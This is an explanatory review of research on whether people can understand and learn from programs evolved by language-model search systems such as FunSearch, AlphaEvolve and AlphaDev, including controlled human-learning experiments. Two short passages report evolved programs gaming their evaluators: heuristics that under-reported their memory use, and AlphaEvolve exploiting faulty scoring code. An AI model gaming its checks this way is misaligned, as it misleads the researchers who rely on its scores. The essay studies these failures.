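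In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, which explained why the size did not follow a simple formula. The researchers checked the proof by hand because it was too difficult for AlphaProof and gave no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. They also found that the construction was very close to one in a paper AlphaEvolve had not been given, and improved only the smaller terms in the formula for the size. People learned something from a model's explanation of evolved code, but they had to verify the explanation and work out how much was new.

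### An answer with no visible pattern

Search mode can produce code and results from which people learn little. One example is the problem of choosing a distribution for two independent random numbers so that their sum is spread as evenly as possible. If we draw both numbers evenly from the same interval, their sum is more likely to fall in the middle than near the ends, just as two dice add up to 7 more often than to 2. On the scale mathematicians use, a perfectly even spread scores 1, and drawing evenly from an interval scores 2/3.

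The best published distribution scored 0.8892. AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. AlphaEvolve's programs then began using gradient methods too, and after several more hours they found a distribution that scores 0.961. It is a step function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is hard to plot.

Georgiev and colleagues don't explain the code that found the distribution, except to say that it added some heuristics that "seemed to work well together" with the gradient methods. The irregular shape may be unavoidable if the best distributions really look like this, and the team suspects that it is one reason the problem is hard for traditional methods. The result is still useful to mathematicians because it proves that a score of 0.961 is possible, but it doesn't show how to construct a better distribution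 by hand or whether scores can get arbitrarily close to 1.

### What changes during a long run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the code that these systems produce during the search. They recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical constructions and programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds, and together the runs contained more than 10,000 different programs.

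On the mathematical tasks, the final best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants. On the contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, length hardly changed. So programs don't always grow rapidly when a search is free to lengthen them. The added constants may matter more to readers than the added lines, because a constant such as 0.95 is rarely explained.

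Adjusting constants was also the most common kind of edit. To see how much it contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust their constants, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. In one case it scored 0.886, while the complete run had reached 0.521. A reader who studies the final program for new ideas may therefore find that the later part of the search mostly changed numbers.

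About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. For each of 36 improvements, the researchers gave a language model the original prompt ten times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically got about 76% of the original score. This suggests that many details of an evolved program are accidental. Comparing several successful programs could help a reader separate the important parts from the rest.

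A language model sorted the edits into nine types. People labelled only a sample of 200, without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the sample. That is enough agreement to show broad patterns, but people and the model may have understood individual programs quite differently.

### Reading to find faults

People also read evolved programs to check for mistakes that the evaluator missed. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an early experiment with caching, or deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory. A language model wrote fifty heuristics in an evolutionary loop, and in the evaluator's tests they improved on a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%. The researchers then read the code and found that all fifty under-reported how much memory they used for their own records. They had exceeded their memory budget, so the comparison with the baseline was unfair.

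Someone reading a program this way needs to know what it is supposed to report, but doesn't have to explain why a heuristic works. This kind of reading becomes harder as programs get longer. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in their evaluators. In one early experiment, it kept proposing irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the scoring code measured them incorrectly.

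### Can models make the code easier to read?

One response to long programs is to look for simpler ones. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. Like Kasenberg and colleagues with their cognitive models, the researchers read the simplest programs that still fitted the data well instead of the best-fitting ones.

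Another response is to have a language model explain the code. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) evolved programs that estimate cause and effect from data. It had three language models each describe 172 evolved and baseline programs, writing one paragraph per program in the style of a scientific paper's methods section. The models were told to describe only what the code does, and the length of the paragraphs served as a rough measure of conceptual complexity. This measure can show that a long program uses only a few familiar steps. But it would probably rate FunSearch's opaque packing heuristic c14 as simple, because its three lines are easy to describe.

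Other tools help people follow the search as it runs. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that explains the code of individual programs and compares versions. Users can suggest ideas, merge programs or ban a search direction. *EvoSpeak* (2025) uses language models to make heuristics from older kinds of evolutionary search more interpretable. Such tools could save readers a lot of time, but a clear explanation can still be wrong, so it needs testing against what the program does.

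Experts may spend much of their effort on the problem statement and the evaluator instead of the finished code. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions. They could learn about their problem this way even if they never understood the final program.

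Mathematicians can also learn from the results without reading any code. In an update on AlphaEvolve by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says he and his colleagues can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, or check their beliefs about which objects are the best possible. He says this improves their intuition and helps them find proofs. If AlphaEvolve finds a counterexample, they can check it directly and drop the inequality, even if the program that found it is unreadable.

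## Have experiments tested whether people learn from machine-made programs?

Most of the insights credited to FunSearch and AlphaDev were reported by people who had also built the search. Researchers have run several controlled experiments comparing people who studied a machine-made program with similar people who didn't, mostly using short logic programs. In some of them people learned from the program, in others it made no measurable difference, and in one case it made them worse at the task.

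### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed judging a learning system partly by what people can learn from it. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate his three criteria:

- A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
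- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone.

An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion. FunSearch returns its results in symbolic form, as the strong criterion requires. The ultra-strong criterion also requires comparing what people learn from the program with what they learn from the data alone, and the published reports don't include that comparison. Jordan Ellenberg says he learns something from FunSearch's programs, but we don't know what he would have learned by spending the same time on a list of the 512 vectors.

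*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for science should aim to meet the ultra-strong criterion. It recommends testing whether people can use a machine's hypothesis correctly, because language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions.

### A family tree disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues used *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that turns examples into a logic program. In plain notation, a program for "grandparent" can look like this:

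```
p(A, C)  if  father(A, B)  and  father(B, C)
p(A, C)  if  father(A, B)  and  mother(B, C)
p(A, C)  if  mother(A, B)  and  father(B, C)
p(A, C)  if  mother(A, B)  and  mother(B, C)
```

The first line means that p holds for A and C if A is the father of some B and B is the father of C.

For the main experiment, the researchers disguised this concept as a problem in made-up chemistry, so that nobody could rely on knowing what a grandparent is. The 43 participants were students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. Twenty-two of them first tried to work out the rule from examples alone. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. This group then answered seven questions about new cases, studied the rules that a system called Metagol had learned, and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task before studying the rules.

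| Group | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.76 |
| Same students, after seeing the rules | 5.24 |
| Other group, rules from the start | 4.33 |

The averages leave out the student who found the rule unaided. Practice could explain part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, so 4.33 is the fairer score to compare with 1.76, and it is still much higher. But the starting score of 1.76 is oddly low. If the questions followed the pattern of the team's earlier test, five of the seven were yes-or-no questions about whether a relation held, and guessing on those alone would give 2.5 points on average. Many students must have left questions unanswered or followed a wrong rule, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would if they had guessed.

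Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The result shows that some rules are hard to find from examples but easy to apply once someone states them. The test measured whether students could predict the rule's results, which is the second of the four grades of understanding. Students didn't have to explain why the rule works or build anything with it.

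### What names add

An earlier experiment by the same team tested what makes such programs easier to follow. The 78 participants, also students with some knowledge of Prolog, each read four programs about family relations. In half of the conditions, the programs used meaningful names such as `father` and `mother`. In the other half, they used names such as `q1` and `q2`, and two-letter codes for the people in the family tree. Students understood the programs better with meaningful names.

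The researchers also asked students what relation each program described. Those who could name it answered more of the seven questions correctly:

| Program | Correct name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The ancestor program is among the shortest, but it is *recursive*, meaning it refers to itself, so a reader has to apply the same rules again for each generation. Fewer than half of the students named it correctly, and they scored lowest on it.

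Students who had to name the program before answering the questions did no better than those who named it afterwards, so finding the right name may be a result of understanding a program rather than a cause of it.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to split off part of a program under its own name. For example, a helper rule for "parent" shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. Splitting programs this way didn't help in general. The only sign of a benefit was weak (p = 0.09), and it appeared for great-grandparent when the names were meaningless and students named the program last.

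### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, moved from classifying examples to playing a game. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three that have the same resource. A learning system called MIPlain found rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a *pair*, two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

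- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. After your opponent's reply you should have no pair left, but be able to win in two.

The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each of two groups. The researchers chose them from 90 because their scores before training were close to average. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15. During training, both groups learned which moves were correct. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules.

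For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in two moves, the group that saw them did better than the other group (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, that group did worse after training (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a *cognitive window*. An explanation helps only if it is short enough for people to take in and takes less mental work to apply than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move is short but saves no work, since players would look for a complete line anyway. The rule for winning in two saves a lot of work because players can count pairs instead of trying every reply. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses when written out, and people who remember only part of it may play worse than if they had never seen it.

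To estimate the mental work, the researchers add up the symbols in every step that a computer would evaluate. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. Finding a single legal move counts as 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer with both boards written out, and 1 for the result "true". This is a crude measure of working memory, but unlike program length, it can distinguish a short program from one that is easy to work through. FunSearch's packing heuristic c14 is only three lines long, yet to predict one placement a reader has to calculate a score for every bin with room.

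The evidence for a fixed length limit is weaker than the evidence that explanations can do harm. The researchers asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing, and used the answers to estimate a limit of two clauses for the online group and four for a group of students. They then used these limits to explain results from largely the same groups, so the limits need testing on new people. Nobody in either group described the three-move strategy well in writing. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, which the researchers think is partly because adults already know the game.

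The participants saw text and pictures that people had made from MIPlain's code, with manual adjustments, and never read the code itself. The harm could therefore come partly from how people presented the longer rule.

### Teaching people to sort

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people *merge sort*, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants put pictures of fruit in order of weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. The researchers varied whether people learned merging or sorting first, and whether they saw explanations of merging based on a machine-learned program. They analysed results from 79 people, about 20 for each of the four combinations.

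People who learned merging before sorting were better at sorting than people who learned them in the opposite order (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had predicted this for merging, because the program describes the basic steps that people would take anyway and offers no shortcut.

Ai and colleagues also compared each person's weighings with 24 versions of standard sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first, those without explanations used a method resembling merge sort in 10% of test problems, compared with 2.5% for those with explanations, who used quicksort somewhat more often. Quicksort also works by dividing a list into parts, so Ai and colleagues take the results as a sign that people rediscovered the general strategy. The groups are too small to show that the explanations made people less likely to use merge sort, but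 there is no sign that the explanations taught them to use it.

### Explanations written by language models

If long programs are hard to read, a language model could explain them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations with a strategy for finding faults. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one broken part and chose the first test to run. The best test rules out about half of the possible faults whatever its result. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information. A split of two and six yields 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven yields 0.54.

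An inductive logic programming system learned the strategy as a set of short programs. Two language models trained on code described the programs, and another model turned the descriptions into explanations for people without a technical background. Researchers then checked the highest-rated explanations for errors and chose which ones to use. They assigned 144 people to three groups. 40 saw no explanation, 62 saw the models' explanations and 42 saw short explanations written by experts. All three groups practised on circuits. The test also covered blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

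The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three areas (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). A study with groups this size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those who read the models' explanations or none. Reading the models' explanations gave no advantage over reading none. This was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, so it mainly suggests a hypothesis for a new experiment.

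Language models acting as judges had rated such explanations above the hand-made templates from the team's earlier experiments. They gave higher ratings to depth and detail, while the experts had written little more than the core rule. A good rating from a model is therefore poor evidence that people will learn from a model's explanation of an evolved program.

### Grandmasters and a network without a program

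People can also learn from a system whose knowledge isn't written as rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, the game-playing system that AlphaDev extends. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how the method finds vectors in the network's internal representations that stand for chess concepts. The researchers then chose positions that illustrate each concept and used them as puzzles.

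Four grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each solved only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of practice, easier puzzles in the last phase, or a general sense of how AlphaZero tends to play.

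Even so, the study weakens the assumption that people need readable code to learn from a machine. Well-chosen examples may be enough for an expert. The grandmasters gained something closer to an ability to predict AlphaZero's choices than to a rule they could write down. They were scored on matching its moves, which doesn't show whether they could use the ideas in their own games. Schut and colleagues also chose the examples by examining the network's internals, which requires more than a record of its moves.

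### An experiment for FunSearch's programs

None of these experiments gave people a program evolved by a language model and tested what they could do with it. FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics would suit such a test because they are short and run quickly, and an evaluator can score any new rule that a reader designs. Experts also disagree about how much the code of c14 helps, whereas c12 is fairly easy to explain, so comparing them would be useful.

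The readers could be people who know scheduling or optimization but haven't read the published analyses of the heuristics. All would get the packing problem, the code for best fit and the human-written skeleton. Chance would then decide who gets what:

| Group | Record of the heuristic's choices | Code of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | yes | with its names and comments |
| Names removed | yes | with neutral names and no comments |
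| Input and output only | yes | no |
| No program | no | no |

The groups with code should also get the record of choices, and all three groups should be able to run the heuristic on the same number of inputs they choose. Any difference between them would then come from the code. The group with neutral names would show how much readers rely on words such as `bins` and `item` rather than on the calculation. People in the last group would learn only that some rule beats best fit, and by how much. Herrmann and Pallez suspected that this knowledge alone had helped them.

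In the first test, readers would see several open bins and a new item, and say where the heuristic would put the item. The test should use cases where the heuristic and best fit disagree, since otherwise someone who has learned nothing could score well by always answering "best fit". For c14, some cases should show the same bins in a different order, because someone who knows only the approximate rule would get these wrong.

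In the second test, readers would write a rule for different items, such as sizes of 30 to 100 in bins of 150. An evaluator would run each rule on new sequences and count the bins used. Readers who understand why c12 avoids small gaps should raise its upper threshold, while those who only memorised the thresholds would leave them unchanged. The last group would take only this test.

People who read c14's code might predict its choices better than people who saw only the choices, but design rules that are no better. That would mean the code helps people follow the heuristic without giving them an idea they can reuse. If the code helped with neither prediction nor design, that would support Herrmann and Pallez's view that they had to study c14 as a black box.

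The main difficulty is finding enough readers. An experiment needs about 16 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups. With three groups for each heuristic and one shared group without a program, the total is 112 people. Detecting half a standard deviation would take about 63 per group, or 441 in all. Giving each reader both heuristics would reduce the number of people needed, but c12 and c14 rest on the same idea, so understanding one would make the other easier to understand. Graduate students are easier to recruit in such numbers than specialists, but their results might not apply to specialists.

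An experiment on c12 and c14 would cover only two programs, both of which researchers have already picked out. To find out how often evolved programs teach people anything, researchers would have to choose programs at random from the best results of many searches, before anyone had read them.

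## Which features of the setups made the results readable?

People understood some of the evolved programs much better than others, and the setups that produced them differ in several ways at once. The table compares seven of the programs. The line counts exclude comments, and the last column shows how well people have understood each program in published readings.

| Program | Length | Skeleton | Human-like names | Known baseline | Known theory | Understanding reached |
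|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512-vector cap set | 33 lines | greedy loop | yes | a set of 496, but no short program | Hill's cap, ways to combine cap sets | explained for a quarter of the set |
| I(12, 7) | 12 lines, then 23 | greedy loop | few | a smaller set, I(11, 7) | how to use such sets, not how to find them | reusable idea, but no explanation |
| A(24, 17) | 18 lines | greedy loop for symmetric sets | yes, one misleading | smaller sets | as for I(12, 7) | readable |
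| c12 | 25 lines | packing loop | yes | best fit | little for these item sizes | explained, with a reusable idea |
| c14 | 5 lines | packing loop | yes | best fit | little for these item sizes | readable; roughly explained after experiments |
| Swap move | part of a 17-instruction routine | none | none | sorting network | sorting networks | all four grades |
| VarSort4 | 37 instructions | none | none | a 66-instruction program | sorting networks, insertion sort | reusable idea (the overall plan) |

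### Short programs

c14 has three working lines, and experts could not work out its strategy from them. c12 is five times as long and much easier to understand. Its length comes from a list of separate cases, and each case depends on one number, the gap that the item would leave. Herrmann and Pallez could therefore draw the whole function as a simple graph of score against gap. They couldn't do this for c14, because a bin's score also depends on the item size, the largest free space and the previous bin in the list.

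A longer function also helped Romera-Paredes and colleagues notice the regularities in I(12, 7). The shorter function compares each digit only with the one four places back, while the longer one also checks the digit eight places back, so all three digits of a group appear together in one condition. A search that strongly favored short programs could have discarded the clearer function.

Short programs are still easier to understand because a reader has fewer lines to account for. AlphaDev's length penalty left few useless instructions in the sorting routines, so readers had reason to think that each one mattered. All seven programs are short enough to read in one sitting, so the table can't show how much understanding declines with length. AlphaEvolve's search programs were longer, and their users found them hard to interpret. Length may not be the only reason, because those programs look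 for mathematical objects instead of describing how to build one.

### Programs that grow without improving

*Genetic programming* evolves programs through selection and changes, which are traditionally random and made without a language model. When programs grow without getting much better, researchers in the field call it *bloat*. The search behind Lion was an extreme case because most statements in its later programs did nothing.

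Statements that have no effect are only a nuisance for readers, since an automatic check can find them. Code that slightly changes the result is harder to deal with, because a reader can't remove a small correction from a formula without testing whether the program still works as well.

FunSearch slightly favors shorter programs, and it also limits bloat by having the language model write the body of each new function from scratch. A useless line survives only if the model writes it again. AlphaEvolve's models usually edit parts of a file, so any line they don't change stays there.

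Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch with random mutations in place of the language model, and these mutations imposed their own limit on program length. Each mutation inserted one new operation and deleted every existing operation with a probability of 0.1. A program with 10 operations would gain one and lose one on average, while a program with 100 would lose about 10, which would probably break it. Without selection, lengths would settle at around 10 operations. The researchers report the programs' scores but not their lengths, so we don't know how much selection increased them.

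### The loop around the function

A skeleton confines the new code to one function and sets what that function's output is used for. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose this design to help the search. If the model also had to write the routine parts, it would have more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole program. The design also helps readers, who can skip the parts that people wrote and concentrate on the new function.

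But readers can't skip the skeleton entirely. Suppose the search had returned a priority function that counts the 2s in a vector. For vectors with two entries, 22 comes first, followed by 02, 12, 20 and 21. The greedy procedure accepts 22 and 02, rejects 12 because it lies on a line with them, accepts 20, and rejects 21 because it lies on a line with 22 and 20. From the vectors without a 2, it then accepts only 00. The finished set is 00, 02, 20 and 22, which are exactly the vectors without a 1, even though the function only counts 2s. A reader who expected a set full of 2s would be surprised to find 00 in it and 12 missing.

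The order in which tied vectors are taken can matter just as much. The full skeleton in the supplement takes them in numerical order. The shorter version in the main paper takes them in the opposite order, because it sorts vectors from lowest to highest priority and then reverses the list. With this version, the function that counts 2s yields 11, 12, 21 and 22, the vectors without a 0. Evolved functions also produce many ties. The one that generates the 512-vector cap set gives only six different scores to the 256 vectors without zeros.

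The bin-packing skeleton also partly causes c14's odd behaviour, because it leaves full bins off the list and so changes which bins are neighbours. The researchers also excluded packing heuristics that explicitly used the number of bins, because they wanted rules that work for collections of any size. Such restrictions help readers by ruling out some strategies before anyone looks at the code.

AlphaDev had no skeleton, but its swap move is the best understood result in the table. The whole sorting routine is 17 instructions, so a reader can follow what happens to any three numbers. A program this small doesn't need a skeleton to be readable.

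In *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn't a milestone in scientific discovery*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that mathematicians had to write problem-specific code for every problem and that the language model had a narrow role. This is a fair objection to giving the model all the credit. But the narrow role made the results easier to read, because the people reading them had written the skeleton and had already worked out most of the program.

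### What happened when the team removed parts of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. The task was to find the full symmetric I(15, 10), which has 3,003 words. Each version had five runs:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
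| One island instead of ten | 0 |
| No evolution: every prompt contains only the starting function | 0 |
| No priority function: the program returns a ranked list of all candidates | 0 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If two versions were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from complete FunSearch 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence. Complete FunSearch had the highest average of the five versions that used Codey, and the average fell especially far without evolution or without the priority function. Even the version in the fifth row kept part of the skeleton, since a fixed greedy procedure still built the set from the ranked list.

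Random mutations did worse than either language model. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 words short of the full set. The researchers could see FunSearch's best programs while tuning the mutations, and they kept finding operations they had to add by hand. The results were still better than they had expected.

A set 240 words short of the full size would give a lower bound of about 2.2191 on the cap set capacity. That is higher than the 2.2184 from I(12, 7), which FunSearch found with a language model but without assuming any symmetry. If the best random run came close to that size, the symmetry that people had learned from a program helped even a search without a language model.

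The ablations measure whether a search succeeds, but not whether anyone understands what it finds. The complete version of FunSearch was the most successful in the table, yet the function it found for I(15, 10) is one of those nobody has explained. Readers could follow the program but not learn much from it. A search with one island or one example per prompt might produce clearer or more confusing code, but nobody has reported a comparison.

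### Code that looks human

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that a language model is biased towards human-like code, which is plausible. Their random mutations drew some constants from a normal distribution, which gives numbers like −0.3718, while the language model's functions contain round numbers like 0.95. The printed list of mutations includes arithmetic and array operations but no conditions or loops, and the researchers spotted the symmetry in the I(12, 7) function by looking at its conditions.

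Code can look human without making sense, however. The A(24, 17) function has a variable called `n_violations`, which sounds like a count of broken rules. But the rules for admissible sets concern pairs and triples of words, and this function processes one word at a time. It adds 2 to the count whenever the digit before the current one isn't zero, which breaks no rule. Similarly, the third line of c14 subtracts each bin's value from the next one's. Programmers often do this to see how a quantity changes over time, but it has no obvious purpose for a list of bins.

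The researchers also chose many of the names in the programs. The specification for each problem includes the function's header, which supplies `item` and `bins` in the packing heuristics and `el`, `n` and `w` in the admissible-set functions. The code of c14 adds only one name, `score`. Meaningful names helped readers in the controlled experiments with logic programs, but that is partly a reason to write the specification well.

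Readers can learn from programs that don't resemble human code, and AlphaDev is the clearest example. Its search used no language model, and its output had register names instead of meaningful variable names. People found the swap move in that output, stated it in one sentence and gave it a descriptive name in the C++ library. Massalin's superoptimizer had no model of human code either, and programmers explained and reused its tricks.

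The best evidence for a useful bias is that FunSearch tends to find symmetric sets even though they are rare. The ablations can't show whether this happens because the language model has a human-like style or because symmetric sets have shorter descriptions, since the skeleton they used already restricted the search to symmetric sets. A better test would be to run the random mutations on I(12, 7) with the original skeleton. If those runs also produced symmetric sets, the language model's style could not be the main reason.

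Sceptics tend to describe the model more modestly. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter calls it "loaded dice" for the mutation step of a genetic algorithm. This fits the evidence quite well, since the model is more likely to produce code that people might write, but nothing makes it favour code that people can explain. Davis, who also sees the model as a source of mutations, calls FunSearch's contribution to mathematics "not unusually great" compared with other uses of AI in mathematical research. In a comment on the same newsletter, he says that some members of the FunSearch team disagreed with parts of his assessment but confirmed that the content was accurate as far as they had checked.

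### A familiar program to compare with

The swap move was easy to explain because people already knew why the sorting network worked. They only had to work out why the routine still worked with one instruction missing, and the reason was a single inequality. Mankowitz and colleagues add that the same pair of steps occurs in sorting networks of various sizes, so one explanation covers many routines.

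A baseline is less help in understanding a new program that has little in common with it. c12 and c14 both improve on best fit. c12 behaves like best fit for very tight fits and differs otherwise, so comparing the two directs readers to the looser fits. c14 resembles best fit only when an item fills a bin exactly. Herrmann and Pallez learned more by comparing c14 with worst fit, which was not one of FunSearch's baselines.

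VarSort4's overall plan differs from its baseline's, but its parts are familiar to programmers. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the savings come mainly from the routine that inserts the fourth number, which their flow diagram shows as a single box. A reader of the diagram therefore understands the plan better than the code that makes it fast. For the similar programs VarSort3 and VarSort5, the main paper gives only lengths and running times, even though VarSort5 has 63 instructions in place of 115.

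For A(24, 17), people had smaller admissible sets to compare with but no simple program that produced them. Existing theory explained what admissible sets are useful for, but not what makes them large, so a reader who finds the constant 0.95 in the code has nothing to check it against. Readers had a similar problem with the 512-vector cap set until Holden derived it from Hill's cap, which mathematicians had studied for decades.

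How readable a result is also depends on what is being claimed about it. A sorting routine is either correct or not, and three numbers have only 13 possible orders to check, counting ties. c12 and c14 save bins on average, so explaining them involves the distribution of item sizes, which doesn't appear in their code. The cap-set programs also have to meet an exact condition, that no three vectors lie on a line, but checking every line doesn't explain why the sets are so large, which is what people want to know.

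### Are short descriptions a sign of structure?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain FunSearch's success partly through *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list itself.

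Most objects, like the coin flips, have no short description. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than N, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. A search that considers only short programs therefore ignores nearly all possible answers. The researchers argue that this is a good bet for highly structured problems, because the best answers are likely to be among the few with short descriptions. They say that FunSearch looks for solutions of low complexity only "in a loose sense", and they present the advantage of doing so as a belief.

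The argument fits A(24, 17) well. Written out, its 237,984 words contain about 5.7 million digits, while the evolved function has 18 lines. But the function also needs the skeleton to produce the set. The skeleton adds about 70 lines, including the seven patterns that people derived from the symmetry. People therefore supplied some of the compression, and they knew about that part before the search began.

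A short description can also be hard for people to understand. A few lines of code can generate numbers that look random. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but not how hard it is to follow, and c14 shows how much these can differ. The measure also doesn't explain why an object is the best of its kind.

FunSearch's program for the communication problem with seven symbols is also short and direct but hard to explain. The earlier record of 367 words came from a related problem, and its discoverers needed further heuristics to adapt the result. FunSearch's function works on the original problem directly, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues say could make the result easier to interpret. But for each symbol, the function computes a weighted sum of the neighbouring symbols and then combines three squares with weights of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and a reader can't tell why those weights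 work.

A packing rule can also be written as a table that lists what to do in each situation, instead of as a program. Özcan and Parkes evolved such tables and could explain them only in part. Herrmann and Pallez later had the same difficulty with c14. Writing a strategy as a short program makes it easier to store and run, but readers may still not be able to work out the strategy from the code.

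None of the ablations tested the complexity argument directly, because every version searched among programs and kept the preference for shorter ones. The comparison with the SAT solver, which searches for the set itself, is a closer test, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

### How much people edited the code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that they "lightly edited" the functions in the FunSearch supplement, but they don't list the changes for each function. So either the model or an editor could have chosen the name `n_violations`.

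The editing seems to have been light, because it left redundant code that a careful editor tidying up the logic would have removed. In c12, three conditions in a row all return 0.98. In the A(24, 17) function, the last line that changes `n_violations` has no effect, because the loop resets the variable before using it again.

The comments help readers follow the code but don't explain it. For example, the function behind FunSearch's cap set of 1,082 nine-entry vectors has short comments on most of its quantities. One comment is "Weight (mod 3) of the full vector", meaning the remainder when the number of nonzero entries is divided by 3. The function combines five such quantities with the multipliers −27, 9, 27, 9 and 1. The comments help readers identify each quantity but don't cover the multipliers.

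The results that taught people the most involved much more human work than editing. The FunSearch team wrote a new program for the 512 vectors. Mankowitz and colleagues credit seven members of their team with analysing AlphaDev's algorithms and helping to prepare the C++ version. Anyone who learns about the swap move from that version, or from the published pseudocode, is reading an explanation that specialists worked out. Testing how readable the search results were would require giving the unedited programs to people who hadn't seen the explanations.

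### Which features we can separate

A close link to something readers already understand comes closest to being necessary for an explanation. Readers could compare the swap move with the sorting network and c12 with best fit, and Holden's explanation of the 512 vectors started from Hill's cap. c14 also had a baseline, but it was too different from the program to help much. Such a link matters less for finding a reusable idea. The researchers got the symmetry from I(12, 7) without a similar program to compare it with and without knowing why it works.

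AlphaDev produced the swap move without a skeleton, meaningful names or a language model trained on human code, so readable results don't require these features. They probably do make longer programs in a high-level language easier to read. The evidence that they help is reasonably good for names, which researchers have tested on readers. It is weaker for skeletons, which make a function's purpose clear but hide part of its effect, and weakest for the language model's human-like style.

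We can't separate the effects of short programs, expert readers, structured problems and human editing, because all seven programs had them in some form. Neither expert readers nor its short length was enough to make c14 readable. But nobody has shown c12 to beginners or published a study of how well unprepared readers understand AlphaDev's raw instructions.

The two systems also differ in almost everything else. FunSearch combined a skeleton, a language model and Python, while AlphaDev used assembly code, a strong length penalty and an exact test of correctness. Davis (2025) counts only four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded, in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. The skeletons for the mathematical problems in the FunSearch paper all use greedy selection, so even with more readers, nobody could tell from these programs how much the skeleton matters.

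A better comparison would change one feature at a time and measure what readers understand. The runs on I(15, 10) already provide much of the material, because they used two language models and random mutations to produce programs for the same problem with the same skeleton. Researchers could choose programs with similar scores, remove the names and comments, and ask readers to predict which of two words each program would rank higher.
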